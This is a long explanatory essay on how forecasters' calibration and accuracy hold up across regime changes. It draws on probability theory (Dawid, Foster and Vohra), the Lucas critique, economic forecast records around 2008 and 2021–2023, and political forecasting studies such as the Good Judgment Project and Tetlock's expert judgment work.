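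How much weight a forecasting system should give the market price also depends on the questions. When Alur and colleagues calculated the best weighted average of their system's forecast and the market price, the market's weight was 0.67 on one set of questions and 0.14 on another. The second set had only 76 questions, so its weight is very uncertain. If a developer adopts the 0.67, and after a change the market price still implies a 5% chance of an event while the system correctly forecasts 25%, the combined forecast is about 12%. If traders notice the change first, the same weight improves the forecast.

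### Dawid's forecaster who expects to be calibrated

Dawid examined whether a forecaster who reasons well could notice a change and adjust. This forecaster is "coherent", meaning that its probabilities obey the laws of probability and it updates them on everything observed so far. Each day it learns whether that day's event happened and gives a probability for the next day's.

Dawid proved that the forecaster must be certain, in advance, that the difference between the average forecast and the share of days on which the event happened will shrink to zero as the number of days grows. This holds for any set of days, as long as the decision to include a day uses only information available the day before.

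According to a forecaster's own probabilities, each error (the outcome minus the forecast) has an average of zero given everything known beforehand. Errors on different days are therefore uncorrelated, and each has a variance of at most 1/4. The average of k errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√k), which is 5 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 1 point after 2,500. These limits are calculated from the forecaster's probabilities, which may not match how the weather actually behaves.

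Dawid thought this result damaged the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster names a temperature each day that they think the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, but over many days the maximum exceeds it 80% of the time. Most people would conclude that the forecaster should name higher temperatures. But a coherent forecaster has to regard the days as independent events with a 50% chance each, so they would see the record as an extraordinary run of luck and no reason to adjust.

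He proposed that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a statistical system, using them while their record is good and changing them when it turns bad. He admitted that this breaks the rules of coherence and doesn't guarantee better forecasts. The statistician Joseph Kadane replied that a fully specified set of beliefs would already include a response to every possible observation and every new theory. No human could write down such a set. On this view, a forecaster surprised by a regime change had not fully specified their beliefs beforehand.

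Dawid doubted that any coherent forecaster could be calibrated in every possible world. Oakes (1985) showed that none can, by constructing, for any given forecaster, a world in which that forecaster fails. When the forecast is x, the event happens with probability x + ½ if x is at most ½, and with probability 1 − x otherwise. Events the forecaster puts at 10% then happen 60% of the time, and events at 80% happen 20% of the time.

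Dawid's theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. *A subjectivist view of calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that without this feedback, forecasters can expect to be calibrated only under stronger conditions, such as independent events. AI forecasters often answer hundreds of questions at once, and one election or war can affect many of them, so even a coherent forecaster shouldn't expect good calibration on such a batch.

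### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can still become calibrated. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can always prevent calibration by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. But if the forecaster picks each forecast partly at random, the opponent can't know the exact number in advance. With the right random procedure, the long-run gap between the forecasts and how often it rains becomes as small as the forecaster likes, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

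Their 2011 review gives a short proof that a forecaster can be calibrated without any evidence about what causes rain. Suppose the forecaster plays a game against nature, and nature must first announce its plan, including the chance of rain on each day given what had happened before. The forecaster could round each chance to the nearest percent and be calibrated to within about a percentage point. When one player's loss is the other's gain, the minimax theorem implies that a player who can randomize does just as well without hearing the opponent's plan. So some random procedure that uses only past outcomes and past forecasts must achieve the same calibration without the announcement.

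Calibration alone is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster understands anything, and it can even favour the less useful forecaster. If it rains every second day, someone who always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25, while someone who alternates correctly between 10% and 90% is miscalibrated by ten points but has a better score of 0.01. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), recommend testing expertise with the Brier score because a forecaster can always make the calibration error small. Current AI forecasters also show discrimination, which this procedure doesn't provide, so their records are better evidence of skill than calibration alone would be.

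But the Brier score can't validate a single forecaster either, because, as Foster and Vohra point out, a tester would need to know the best score anyone could have achieved. In the base-rate example, 0.21 looks bad until we learn that the best possible score was 0.1875. Comparing forecasters on the same questions avoids this problem, and Foster and Vohra's review describes tests that can identify the informed expert when one of two rivals is informed. After a regime change, however, all the rivals may be using the same outdated information.

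### The months after a change

A guarantee of calibration in the long run allows any finite period of bad forecasts. Suppose a forecaster has made 2,000 forecasts of 10%, and exactly 10% of the events happened. The rate then rises to 25%, but the forecaster gives 10% another 100 times. If 25 of those events happen, the frequency over the whole record is 10.7%, so the record still looks excellent even though the latest forecasts were 15 points too low. A forecaster that always gave the observed frequency so far would by then have raised its forecast only to 10.7%.

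Looking only at recent forecasts helps reveal a change, but small samples are noisy. Suppose a tester suspects a change whenever at least five of the last 20 events happen. If the rate is still 10% and the events are independent, this rule raises a false alarm about 4% of the time. If the rate has risen to 25%, the rule misses the change about 41% of the time. The evidence is weaker still when the questions depend on one another. Refitting a correction as outcomes arrive can shorten the delay, but it still requires waiting for outcomes.

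### Forecasts that change what happens

In all these examples the forecast doesn't affect the event. But a widely read warning of an epidemic may lead people to take precautions that prevent it, and a widely read forecast of a bank failure may lead depositors to withdraw their money and cause the failure.

Suppose an outbreak has a 60% chance if nobody reads the forecast, and every ten points of a published forecast reduce that chance by five points. Publishing a forecast of 60% lowers the chance to 30%, so the forecast is miscalibrated. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it makes the chance 40%. If the forecast is about a bank failing, several forecasts may each be accurate once published, since a low one reassures depositors and a high one alarms them.

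A forecaster could build a calibrated record while few people pay attention to it, then lose its calibration because it becomes influential. Xu and colleagues warn of this risk in financial markets, but existing tests of AI forecasters don't show whether it happens.

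## What happened to economic forecasters' records after structural breaks?

Economists have published dated forecasts of growth and inflation for more than half a century. In the United States, the Survey of Professional Forecasters collects forecasts from economists outside the Federal Reserve, which releases its own staff forecasts after about five years. Both records include the oil shocks of the 1970s, the fall in inflation after 1980 and the financial crisis of 2008. Economists made these forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, so leaked answers can't contaminate them as they do language models' backtests on economic history.

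Economists call a regime change a structural break. Rossi (2021), in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities*, compares two sets of US inflation forecasts with actual inflation. Both were too low between 1970 and 1980 and then too high for two decades. An average over the whole period would hide much of this.

### The Lucas critique

In the early 1970s, economists used statistical models of the post-war economy to estimate how much unemployment a government could avoid by accepting higher inflation. The models had good short-term forecasting records. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) argued that those records were no evidence about the effects of a new policy. A model's equations summarise how people behave, and people decide what to do partly by predicting what the government will do. A new policy changes those predictions, so it also changes people's behaviour and the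 equations that describe it. Economists now call this argument the Lucas critique.

Lucas's main example is the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment or output. Suppose firms see the price of their own product immediately but learn about other prices later. When their own price rises, they can't tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are rising. They respond by producing somewhat more. For the whole economy, in percentage terms,

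output = normal output + θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how strongly firms respond when they believe their price has risen relative to others. The factor θ is τ² / (τ² + σ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and people expect inflation of 2%. Output is 1% above normal in years when inflation is 4%, and 1% below normal in years when it is zero. An economist who studies these years finds a dependable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government then holds inflation at 4%, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation closes, and output returns to normal, but the old equation still predicts a 1% gain.

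The slope, θβ, can change too. If β is 1 and the two variances are equal, the slope is 0.5. If the general price level becomes more erratic and σ² quadruples, the slope falls to 0.2, because firms learn that a rise in their own price usually means all prices are rising.

The errors can be large. Lucas compared two investment tax credits of the same size, one that firms expect to be permanent and one they expect to end soon. Firms hurry to buy equipment before a temporary credit ends, so it could raise investment about seven times as much as a permanent one. For a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one, he put the ratio of the two effects at about 4.5. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and said that a more realistic delay would probably reduce the ratio.

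Lucas thought his argument was only occasionally important for short-term forecasting and did not discredit it. Forecasters of the time rarely relied on their published equations alone. When a model had made several errors in the same direction, they adjusted its constant term to compensate, which is why the Wharton model's actual forecasts beat those from its published equations. Such corrections work while relationships drift slowly, but they don't show where the drift will lead. They also fail when behaviour jumps, as Lucas expected it to after a temporary income-tax surcharge. Phillips curves roughly predicted the first phase of the inflation of the early 1970s, but not the worsening trade-off between inflation and unemployment that followed.

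### Shifts in the long-run average

The Lucas critique explains why relationships change, but many changes do little harm to forecasts. The econometricians Michael Clements and David Hendry worked out which changes are harmful. *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, describes their main result. Many economic models assume that a variable will return towards a long-run average, so their forecasts go wrong repeatedly when that average shifts abruptly.

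Take a model in which inflation closes a fifth of the gap to its average each period, so 80% of the gap persists. If μ is the average and y is the current value, the forecast for h periods ahead is

μ + 0.8^h × (y − μ)

Suppose the model learned an average of 2, and the average then moves to 6. Once the current value has reached 6, the model forecasts 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2 for the next period and 2 + 0.41 × 4 = 3.64 for four periods ahead. The right forecast for both is 6, meaning no change. The model keeps predicting a fall that doesn't happen, so its forecasts are too low every period until somebody updates the average.

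The same error distorts probabilities. Suppose the random movement each period has a standard deviation of 1, and the question is whether the value will exceed 5.5. For the next period, the model gives a probability of 38% when the true one is 69%. For four periods ahead, it gives 11% when the true one is 63%. The longer-horizon forecast is much worse because it moves further back toward the average from before the break.

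Changes that leave averages and trends intact tend to cause errors with no consistent direction. Suppose a variable's average stays at 2 but its persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.3. A model that still uses 0.8 forecasts 2.8 from a value of 3, when it should forecast 2.3, and 1.2 from a value of 1, when it should forecast 1.7. These errors are equal and opposite, so they cancel over time. Leaving out a relevant variable also causes little systematic error as long as that variable's average doesn't change. Hendry (2000), in *A General Forecast-error Taxonomy*, concludes that shifts in averages and trends are a major cause of systematic forecast failure and that other sources seem to pose fewer problems.

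Understanding the economy doesn't protect a forecaster from such a shift. In the example, the model was exactly right until the average moved. Fitting past data better would only have made its forecasts return more precisely to the old average of 2.

Knowing that the average has shifted is not always enough either. Suppose the model's constant term stays the same and its persistence rises from 0.8 to about 0.93. The long-run average then rises from 2 to 6, but the variable approaches it slowly. From a value of 2, the right forecast for the next period is 2.27, and the unchanged model forecasts 2.0. A forecaster who learns that the new average is 6 but keeps the old persistence forecasts 2.8, an error twice as large as the unchanged model's. Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and Hendry (2023) found that correcting for a shift in this situation can produce worse forecasts than ignoring it. They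 concluded that the size of the error depends on the gap between the long-run average and the current value.

Forecasters can keep making the same error long after a structural break. After the financial crisis, the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the UK government's official forecasts, repeatedly predicted a recovery in productivity that didn't arrive. The Economics Observatory, a website where economists answer questions from the public, cites these forecasts as an example of systematic failure caused by a change in a long-run average or trend.

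### How often predictors stop working

Stock and Watson, in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (1996), found widespread instability in the relationships among 76 monthly US series from the post-war period. They tested 5,700 pairs, using each series to help forecast every other. They also tried models that let relationships drift over time, but these had limited success in improving on models with fixed relationships. Detecting that a relationship has changed may therefore not help much in forecasting what comes next.

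Stock and Watson (2003), in *Forecasting Output and Inflation*, asked whether predictors that had worked well continued to do so. They examined up to 38 indicators, mostly asset prices such as interest rates and share prices, in seven rich countries between 1959 and 1999. Some predicted growth or inflation in some countries at some times, but a good past record was largely unrelated to later performance. For example, forecasts of US industrial production based on a popular indicator, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, were substantially more accurate than a simple benchmark from 1971 to 1984 but substantially less accurate from 1985 to 1999.

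Rossi's review describes the same pattern in financial markets. Oil prices helped predict share prices in the 1970s but not afterwards. Until about 1990, differences between British and American interest rates predicted the pound-dollar exchange rate somewhat better than a forecast of no change, but that advantage then seems to have disappeared. Models that had predicted share returns well, especially around the oil shock of the early 1970s, later predicted them less accurately than the historical average did.

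Such reversals have two main explanations. One is that traders adopt any method that works, and their trades move prices until it stops working. The performance of some trading rules vanished soon after researchers published them, which supports this explanation. The other is that the method never worked, and researchers who tried many predictors found one that happened to fit.

### Inflation became both easier and harder to forecast

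A forecaster's errors can shrink while its advantage over a simple rule disappears. Stock and Watson (2007), in *Why Has U.S. Inflation Become Harder to Forecast?*, compared several methods of forecasting US inflation over the next year, using only data from before each forecast date. One method used inflation's own past changes, and another, a Phillips curve, added unemployment. A third, a simple rule that Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian proposed in 2001, predicted that inflation over the next four quarters would equal its average over the last four.

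The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of its average squared error) in percentage points. The errors in the last two rows are calculated from the ratios that Stock and Watson report.

| Method | 1970–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation's own past changes | 1.89 | 0.62 |
| Average of the last four quarters | 1.95 | 0.58 |
| Phillips curve with unemployment | 1.77 | 0.75 |

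Every method's errors fell by more than half because inflation became less volatile, but the Phillips curve went from the most accurate method to the least accurate. Its squared error went from 12% below the first method's to 48% above it. Such comparisons are uncertain. Stock and Watson report standard errors of 0.05 to 0.20 for ratios like these, and they cite work arguing that the statistical case against the Phillips curve isn't conclusive. But the same deterioration appeared for almost every measure of economic activity they tried.

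They explain the change by splitting inflation into a lasting trend and temporary noise. The noise stayed about the same size from the 1950s onwards, but the trend's typical quarterly movement changed from about 0.5 points until 1970 to almost 1.5 points from then until 1983, and to less than 0.2 points after 1990. The latest figures are most informative when the trend moves a lot. The simple rule did well after 1984 because the trend barely moved, so averaging a full year removed the noise.

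An old record can become relevant again if the conditions it was set in return. One model estimated on data from 1953 to 1971 forecast badly in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then well in the late 1980s and 1990s, when the trend was stable again. Stock and Watson warned against relying on any fixed-parameter model, including the best performers at the time, because the process had changed before and could change again.

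Such a change can also make the ranges around forecasts too narrow or too wide. If a forecaster in 2004 had built a 90% range from errors since 1984, assuming they were normally distributed, it would have extended about one point either side of the forecast. If errors had then returned to their 1970–1983 size, the outcome would have fallen inside that range only 41% of the time, even with unbiased forecasts. A range built in 1984 from the previous 14 years of errors would have extended about three points either side and contained almost every outcome for the next two decades.

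### A test for forecast breakdown

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi developed a statistical test for whether a model's forecasts have become worse than its past fit would suggest, in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns* (2009). It starts with a quantity called the surprise loss. "Loss" is any measure of error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome:

surprise loss = loss on a new forecast − average loss on the data used to fit the model

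If nothing has changed, the surprise loss should average about zero over many forecasts. A clearly positive average indicates a breakdown. In the simplest case, a researcher fits the model once on m past observations and then makes n forecasts. If s is the standard deviation of the losses, the test statistic is

t = average surprise loss ÷ (s × √(1/n + 1/m))

The 1/n term allows for luck in the new forecasts, and the 1/m term for luck in the period used for fitting. The calculation of s has to allow for any correlation between losses on nearby dates. Values of t above about 1.64 would occur by chance only 5% of the time.

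Suppose a model had an average squared error of 1.0 over 100 quarters of past data and 1.6 over the next 20 quarters. The average surprise loss is 0.6. If s is 1.41, t is 0.6 ÷ 0.346, or 1.73, which suggests a breakdown. However, a model fits the data used to estimate it slightly too well. With five estimated parameters and 100 observations, the expected gap is about 0.1 even if nothing changes. Subtracting that lowers t to about 1.44, which is no longer significant. Even a 60% increase in average squared error can therefore take more than five years to distinguish from bad luck.

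Giacomini and Rossi found that Phillips-curve forecasts of US inflation broke down. They linked the breakdown to inflation volatility and to changes in how the Federal Reserve responded to the economy. The second link is what one would expect from the Lucas critique, since a change in policy altered a relationship that forecasters relied on.

Checking a model's equations for breaks can't replace testing its forecasts. Rossi considers a model that omits a variable x, which affects the outcome with strength β. The model's expected squared error is the variance of the unpredictable part of the outcome plus β² times the variance of x. If β and both variances are 1, the error is 2. If the variance of x rises to 4, the error rises to 5 although β hasn't changed. If β instead doubles while the variance of x falls to 0.25, the error is still 2 although the relationship has changed.

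The test is hard to apply to an AI forecaster. If the model memorized some answers from before its training cutoff, its past loss will be too low, and its surprise loss can be positive even if conditions haven't changed.

### The recession of 2008 and the inflation of 2021–2023

In Rossi's data, the Federal Reserve's staff and the professional forecasters predicted US growth three quarters ahead fairly well from 2003 to 2007. Both then greatly underestimated the fall in output during the crisis. The professionals' errors were larger than the Fed's, but the Fed overestimated the recovery by more afterwards. Some economic indicators would have helped. But Rossi, citing earlier work by Serena Ng and Jonathan Wright, reports that these were not the ones useful in normal times, so a forecaster who chose indicators by their record would have chosen the wrong ones.

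Professional forecasters also give probabilities for ranges of growth, so researchers can check their calibration as well as their central forecasts. According to Rossi, these ranges generally contained the outcome in normal times but were too optimistic in both recessions in her sample (2001 and 2007–2009). A record made up mostly of ordinary quarters gives these failures little weight. Central banks changed their ranges faster. Their ranges matched the professionals' before 2007 and became much more pessimistic afterwards.

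The next large failure was in the opposite direction, when forecasters greatly underestimated inflation. In December 2020, the median Federal Reserve policymaker forecast US inflation of 1.8% for 2021, but it exceeded 5%. A year later, the median forecast for 2022 was 2.6%, and inflation exceeded 5% again. The Fed publishes the typical size of past errors alongside these forecasts. For inflation a year ahead, it was about one percentage point, and the Fed says outcomes should fall within that distance of the forecast about 70% of the time if the future resembles the previous two decades. Both errors were about three times that size or larger. Accuracy then recovered quickly. In December 2022, the median forecast for 2023 was 3.1%, and inflation was a little under 3%.

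British forecasts missed by even more. In May 2021, the Bank of England expected inflation to be close to its 2% target by late 2022, but it reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and outside forecasters of the British economy had worsened similarly. He thought unusually large errors had probably been inevitable in those years.

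Bernanke nevertheless criticised the Bank's outdated software and recommended changes to its methods. He advised the Bank to replace its fan charts, which show a forecast as a central path surrounded by shaded probability bands, with alternative scenarios. A scenario describes what would happen if, say, energy prices doubled, but it usually doesn't give a probability, so this change would make it harder to check the Bank's calibration.

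### Unforeseeable shocks or poor calibration?

One defence of these forecasters is that their errors were bad luck, because nobody could have predicted the pandemic's effects on supply or Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This is largely persuasive for the central forecasts. A forecaster who predicted 2% inflation in May 2021 could not have known that a war would raise gas prices the following year.

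The defence is weaker for the ranges. A forecaster who can't predict when an energy shock will happen can still estimate how often such shocks happen, and a 90% range is partly a claim about that frequency. A range based only on two quiet decades will allow for too few shocks. The typical inflation errors of 1970–1983 were about three times as large as those of 1984–2004, so forecasters had evidence that large errors were possible. Even when a forecast makes full use of the evidence, its range can become too narrow. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) describes a case in which a predictor's relationship with the outcome stays the same, but the outcome becomes more variable and the forecasts lose their power. The central forecast may still be the best available in that case.

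Long runs of errors in one direction are also hard to attribute to luck. If yearly errors were independent and equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of ten in a row in the same direction would be about 1 in 500. Real errors aren't fully independent, and Rossi notes that unpredictable oil prices repeatedly pushed inflation up in the 1970s. But forecasts were then too high for twenty years. A model that keeps returning to an outdated average seems a likelier explanation than two decades of shocks that happened to lower inflation.

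The records since 1970 contain only a handful of independent regime changes, too few to estimate precisely how badly calibrated the forecasters were. Thousands of individual forecasts missed the inflation of 2021 and 2022, but they all missed the same event. A forecaster whose 90% ranges failed in two regime changes might have been badly calibrated or might have been unlucky. The evidence for poor calibration therefore comes more from the way forecasters built their ranges and the persistence of their errors than from the number of outcomes that fell outside those ranges.

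### Why simple rules often survive a break

After a shift in the average, a "no change" forecast is more accurate than the more sophisticated model in the earlier example because it doesn't use an estimate of the average that could become outdated. In normal times, it is less accurate than the model. The table gives the expected squared error one period ahead, assuming each period's random movement has a variance of 1.

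| Forecast | Average still 2 | Average now 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Model that returns to 2 | 1.00 | 1.64 |
| No change | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Model plus its latest error | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Model plus the average of its last four errors | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The last two methods are versions of the correction that Lucas saw forecasters making in the 1970s. If the model forecast 5.2 and the outcome was 6, the forecaster adds the missing 0.8 to the next forecast. This removes the bias but also adds the random part of the latest error. In normal times, that doubles the expected squared error compared with the original model. Averaging four errors adds less noise, but the forecaster must wait four periods after the shift for the full benefit. The figures in the right-hand column apply after those four periods.

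Whether "no change" forecasts better than the outdated model after a shift depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise. If the random movement had a variance of 9, the outdated model would have an expected squared error of 9.64 after the shift, compared with 10 for "no change".

During the Great Recession, standard statistical models estimated on British data up to 2007 made large errors in forecasting output growth from 2008 to 2011. Adding the latest error to the forecast, or using a version of the model that forecasts only changes, avoided significant failure. Standard models forecast unemployment well, as it rose only from 5.5% to about 8% even though output fell by 6%. The same corrections made the unemployment forecasts for 2010 worse.

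*SynForecast* (2026) tests how a method's use of history affects its response to a break. The researchers generated artificial monthly series in sets of 300, then made identical copies with one sudden shift in level, three times a typical standard deviation. Three methods forecast the last 18 months of both versions. The simplest, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier, was unaffected unless the shift fell within its last year of data. A neural network that used only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by earlier shifts but did much worse when the shift fell inside that window. A method that smooths the whole history lost a little accuracy after any shift at least six months old, and it handled a shift six months back far better than the other two. Using only recent data therefore helps only once that data no longer includes months from before the break.

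### Why averages help, and when they don't

*Forecasting Output and Inflation* reports a puzzling result. The individual indicators were unstable, but averages of their forecasts reliably beat simple benchmarks. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. For any set of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the forecasts

In the example, the outdated model forecasts 5.2, "no change" forecasts 6, and the outcome is 6. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0, which average 0.32. The average of the two forecasts is 5.6, with a squared error of 0.16. The difference between 0.32 and 0.16 is the variance of the two forecasts. The average forecast does worse than "no change", but a forecaster who didn't know whether the shift had happened would have avoided the full error of the outdated model by using it.

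Averaging forecasts works well after breaks when the methods fail at different times or in different directions, but it isn't always the best choice. For British output growth and unemployment, the average of several models' forecasts never had the smallest or second-smallest error.

By the same formula, averaging ten models that all forecast 5.2 gains nothing, because their variance is zero. Professional economists use many of the same models and data, and their average forecast missed the depth of the 2008 recession because most of them expected a milder one. The problem is worse for AI forecasters that average several runs of one language model, because if the model has learned an outdated base rate, every run is likely to start from it.

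## Does human forecasting skill last through political change?

Political forecasting has no equivalent of the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected regular forecasts for half a century. Most of what researchers know about political forecasters comes from a few tournaments and long-running studies. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, sponsored the largest tournament from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), the tournament drew more than 25,000 forecasters, who made well over a million predictions.

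### Two seasons of the Good Judgment Project

The Good Judgment Project was one of five university teams that competed in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the project's first two seasons, from September 2011 to April 2012 and from June 2012 to April 2013. In total, 199 questions closed, 85 in the first season and 114 in the second. IARPA, rather than the researchers, chose the questions. One asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before January 1, 2012, and he left in November. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most, and forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed.

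The volunteers had at least a bachelor's degree and had taken about two hours of tests. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone, work alone while seeing the crowd's forecasts, work in teams or trade in a prediction market. They also gave some volunteers 45 minutes of training. After the first season, they took the five best forecasters from each of the 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people, the first superforecasters, into five elite teams.

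The table shows how three groups did in the second season on questions that stayed open for at least a month. The tournament added the errors on Yes and No, which doubles the usual Brier score, so the table halves the tournament's scores.

| Group | Forecasts in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Ordinary teams, with training | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
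| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters did slightly better in a question's first week than untrained individuals did in its last.

### How many kept their rank

If the 60 had been lucky in the first season, their scores should have fallen back towards the average in the second, an effect called regression to the mean. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a later paper on the project, reports that superforecasters did not show the expected regression in either of two consecutive years.

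About 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes its figures from Tetlock's book about the project. Across all forecasters, the correlation between one year's performance and the next was 0.65.

These two numbers are inconsistent unless something else helped the superforecasters. If scores follow a bell curve, the top 2% of forecasters are on average about 2.4 standard deviations better than the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, they should fall to about 1.6 the following year. They would still be better than roughly 94% of forecasters on average, but only about a quarter of them would remain in the top 2%. Part of the difference may come from how the project defined superforecaster status, but the elite teams probably explain more of it. In the second season,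 superforecasters answered 95 questions each, against 61 for ordinary team members, and made 7.8 predictions per question, against about 1.6. The project selected people for skill and then changed their working conditions, so their second-season scores can't separate the two effects.

*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) provides a cleaner test because it leaves out the elite teams. It covers 743 other forecasters who took part in both seasons and made at least 30 predictions. The typical forecaster had tried only about 15 of the first 25 questions by the time they closed. The researchers then picked the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters and followed both groups through the other 174 questions. The gap between the groups averaged 0.54 standard deviations and lasted until the end. Some of the gap must reflect training and teamwork, because forecasters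 who had those advantages early mostly kept them.

Forecasters who did well on one region also tended to do well on others, and skill carried over in the same way between short and long questions and between answer formats. So the project gives good evidence that some people forecast politics better than others and that their advantage lasts from one season to the next across many topics.

The first two seasons don't settle whether this skill lasts through political change. They were adjacent, and most questions closed within a few months. They began after the first Arab uprisings and ended before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014 and Islamic State captured Mosul that June. Because the tournament ran into 2015, comparing the superforecasters' calibration before and after those two events would be a more direct test. AI Impacts also cautions that the results may not extend to technological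 change, which the later Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament covered.

### Staying ahead while everyone is wrong

The forecasters chose which questions to answer, so anyone who picked easy ones would have had an unfair advantage. Mellers and colleagues therefore standardised the scores, measuring how far each forecaster's score on a question was from the average, in units of the spread among forecasters. This removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it also hides any decline shared by all forecasters.

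A forecaster can stay at the top of a ranking after conditions change even though their forecasts have become less accurate. Suppose events of some kind happen 20% of the time, and the best forecaster predicts 20% while the others predict 10%. The best forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.16 and the others' is 0.17, where lower is better. If the events start to happen 40% of the time and nobody adjusts, the expected scores become 0.28 and 0.33. The best forecaster's lead has grown from 0.01 to 0.05, but their forecasts, which were perfectly calibrated, are now 20 percentage points too low.

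The 2014 paper's evidence on calibration is mostly favorable. Superforecasters were clearly better calibrated than trained members of ordinary teams. Every group was somewhat overconfident, especially when forecasters claimed certainty. Predictions made with 100% confidence were right only about 70% of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to a lack of updating. Human forecasters may therefore be slow to notice change, although superforecasters updated far more often than the rest.

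Forecasters can score badly on a surprise even when their method is sound, as one question shows. In September 2011 the forecasters estimated the chance that a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, roughly how often such events occur in four months, and lowered the figure as the time remaining shrank. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams did worse on the question than untrained individuals, scoring 0.72 against 0.66 on the halved scale, equivalent to steady forecasts of about 15% and 19%. The killing was a rare event, not a change in underlying conditions, so it gave the trained teams no reason to change their method. But their forecasts on December 10 would have been the same if it had been the first of many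 such clashes.

### Experts at the end of the Cold War

Tetlock's earlier study, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, ran for almost 20 years and spanned a regime change. According to Collins, in a work of the same title, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. In 1988 the questions included whether apartheid would end without violence, whether a coup would oust Mikhail Gorbachev and whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf.

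Tetlock has co-written two rather different summaries of the results. In the 2015 paper, Mellers and colleagues wrote that experts often struggled to beat simple statistical rules or even chance. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. They say the experts had trouble beating specialists from other fields, and trouble beating a rule that assumed leaders, policies and economic conditions would change as often as they had in the past. But they say the study did not show that experts were no better than random guessing. In both summaries, the experts' lead over simple rules was small. The study also found that "foxes", people who draw on many ideas, were less overconfident than "hedgehogs", who apply one big theory to everything.

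A rule based on past frequencies held up well even in the years when the Soviet Union collapsed. Most governments, policies and growth rates don't change much in a given year, even when the international system does, and averaging over all of them favors forecasters who expect continuity. Results pooled over two decades also can't show whether the experts' calibration worsened after 1989, since opposite errors in different periods can cancel out.

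AI Impacts quotes Tetlock as saying that the experts became less accurate the further ahead they predicted, with their accuracy declining towards chance by five years. Tetlock and colleagues add that the rate of decline depended on the region, the moment in history and the kind of outcome.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

In a small side project, experts made much longer-range forecasts. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and also estimated the chance of 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

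The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with those of a rule that predicts the same probability for every case: the frequency with which the event later occurred. The rule is hard to beat because nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Horizon | Nuclear: rule | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Borders: rule | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
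| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Nuclear specialists gave countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years an average 72% chance of doing so, and gave other countries 9%. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea tested its first in 2006. Border specialists did no better than other forecasters on border questions. For all forecasters, errors grew about 2.5 times as fast on border questions as on nuclear questions as they forecast further ahead.

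Calibration held up surprisingly well. The miscalibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 to 0.003 for every group, equivalent to a typical gap of about five percentage points between forecast and frequency. This is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because 65% of all answers were zero. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. A forecaster who thought a risk was 1% and one who thought it was 4% would therefore both have answered zero, and that difference matters a great deal for rare events.

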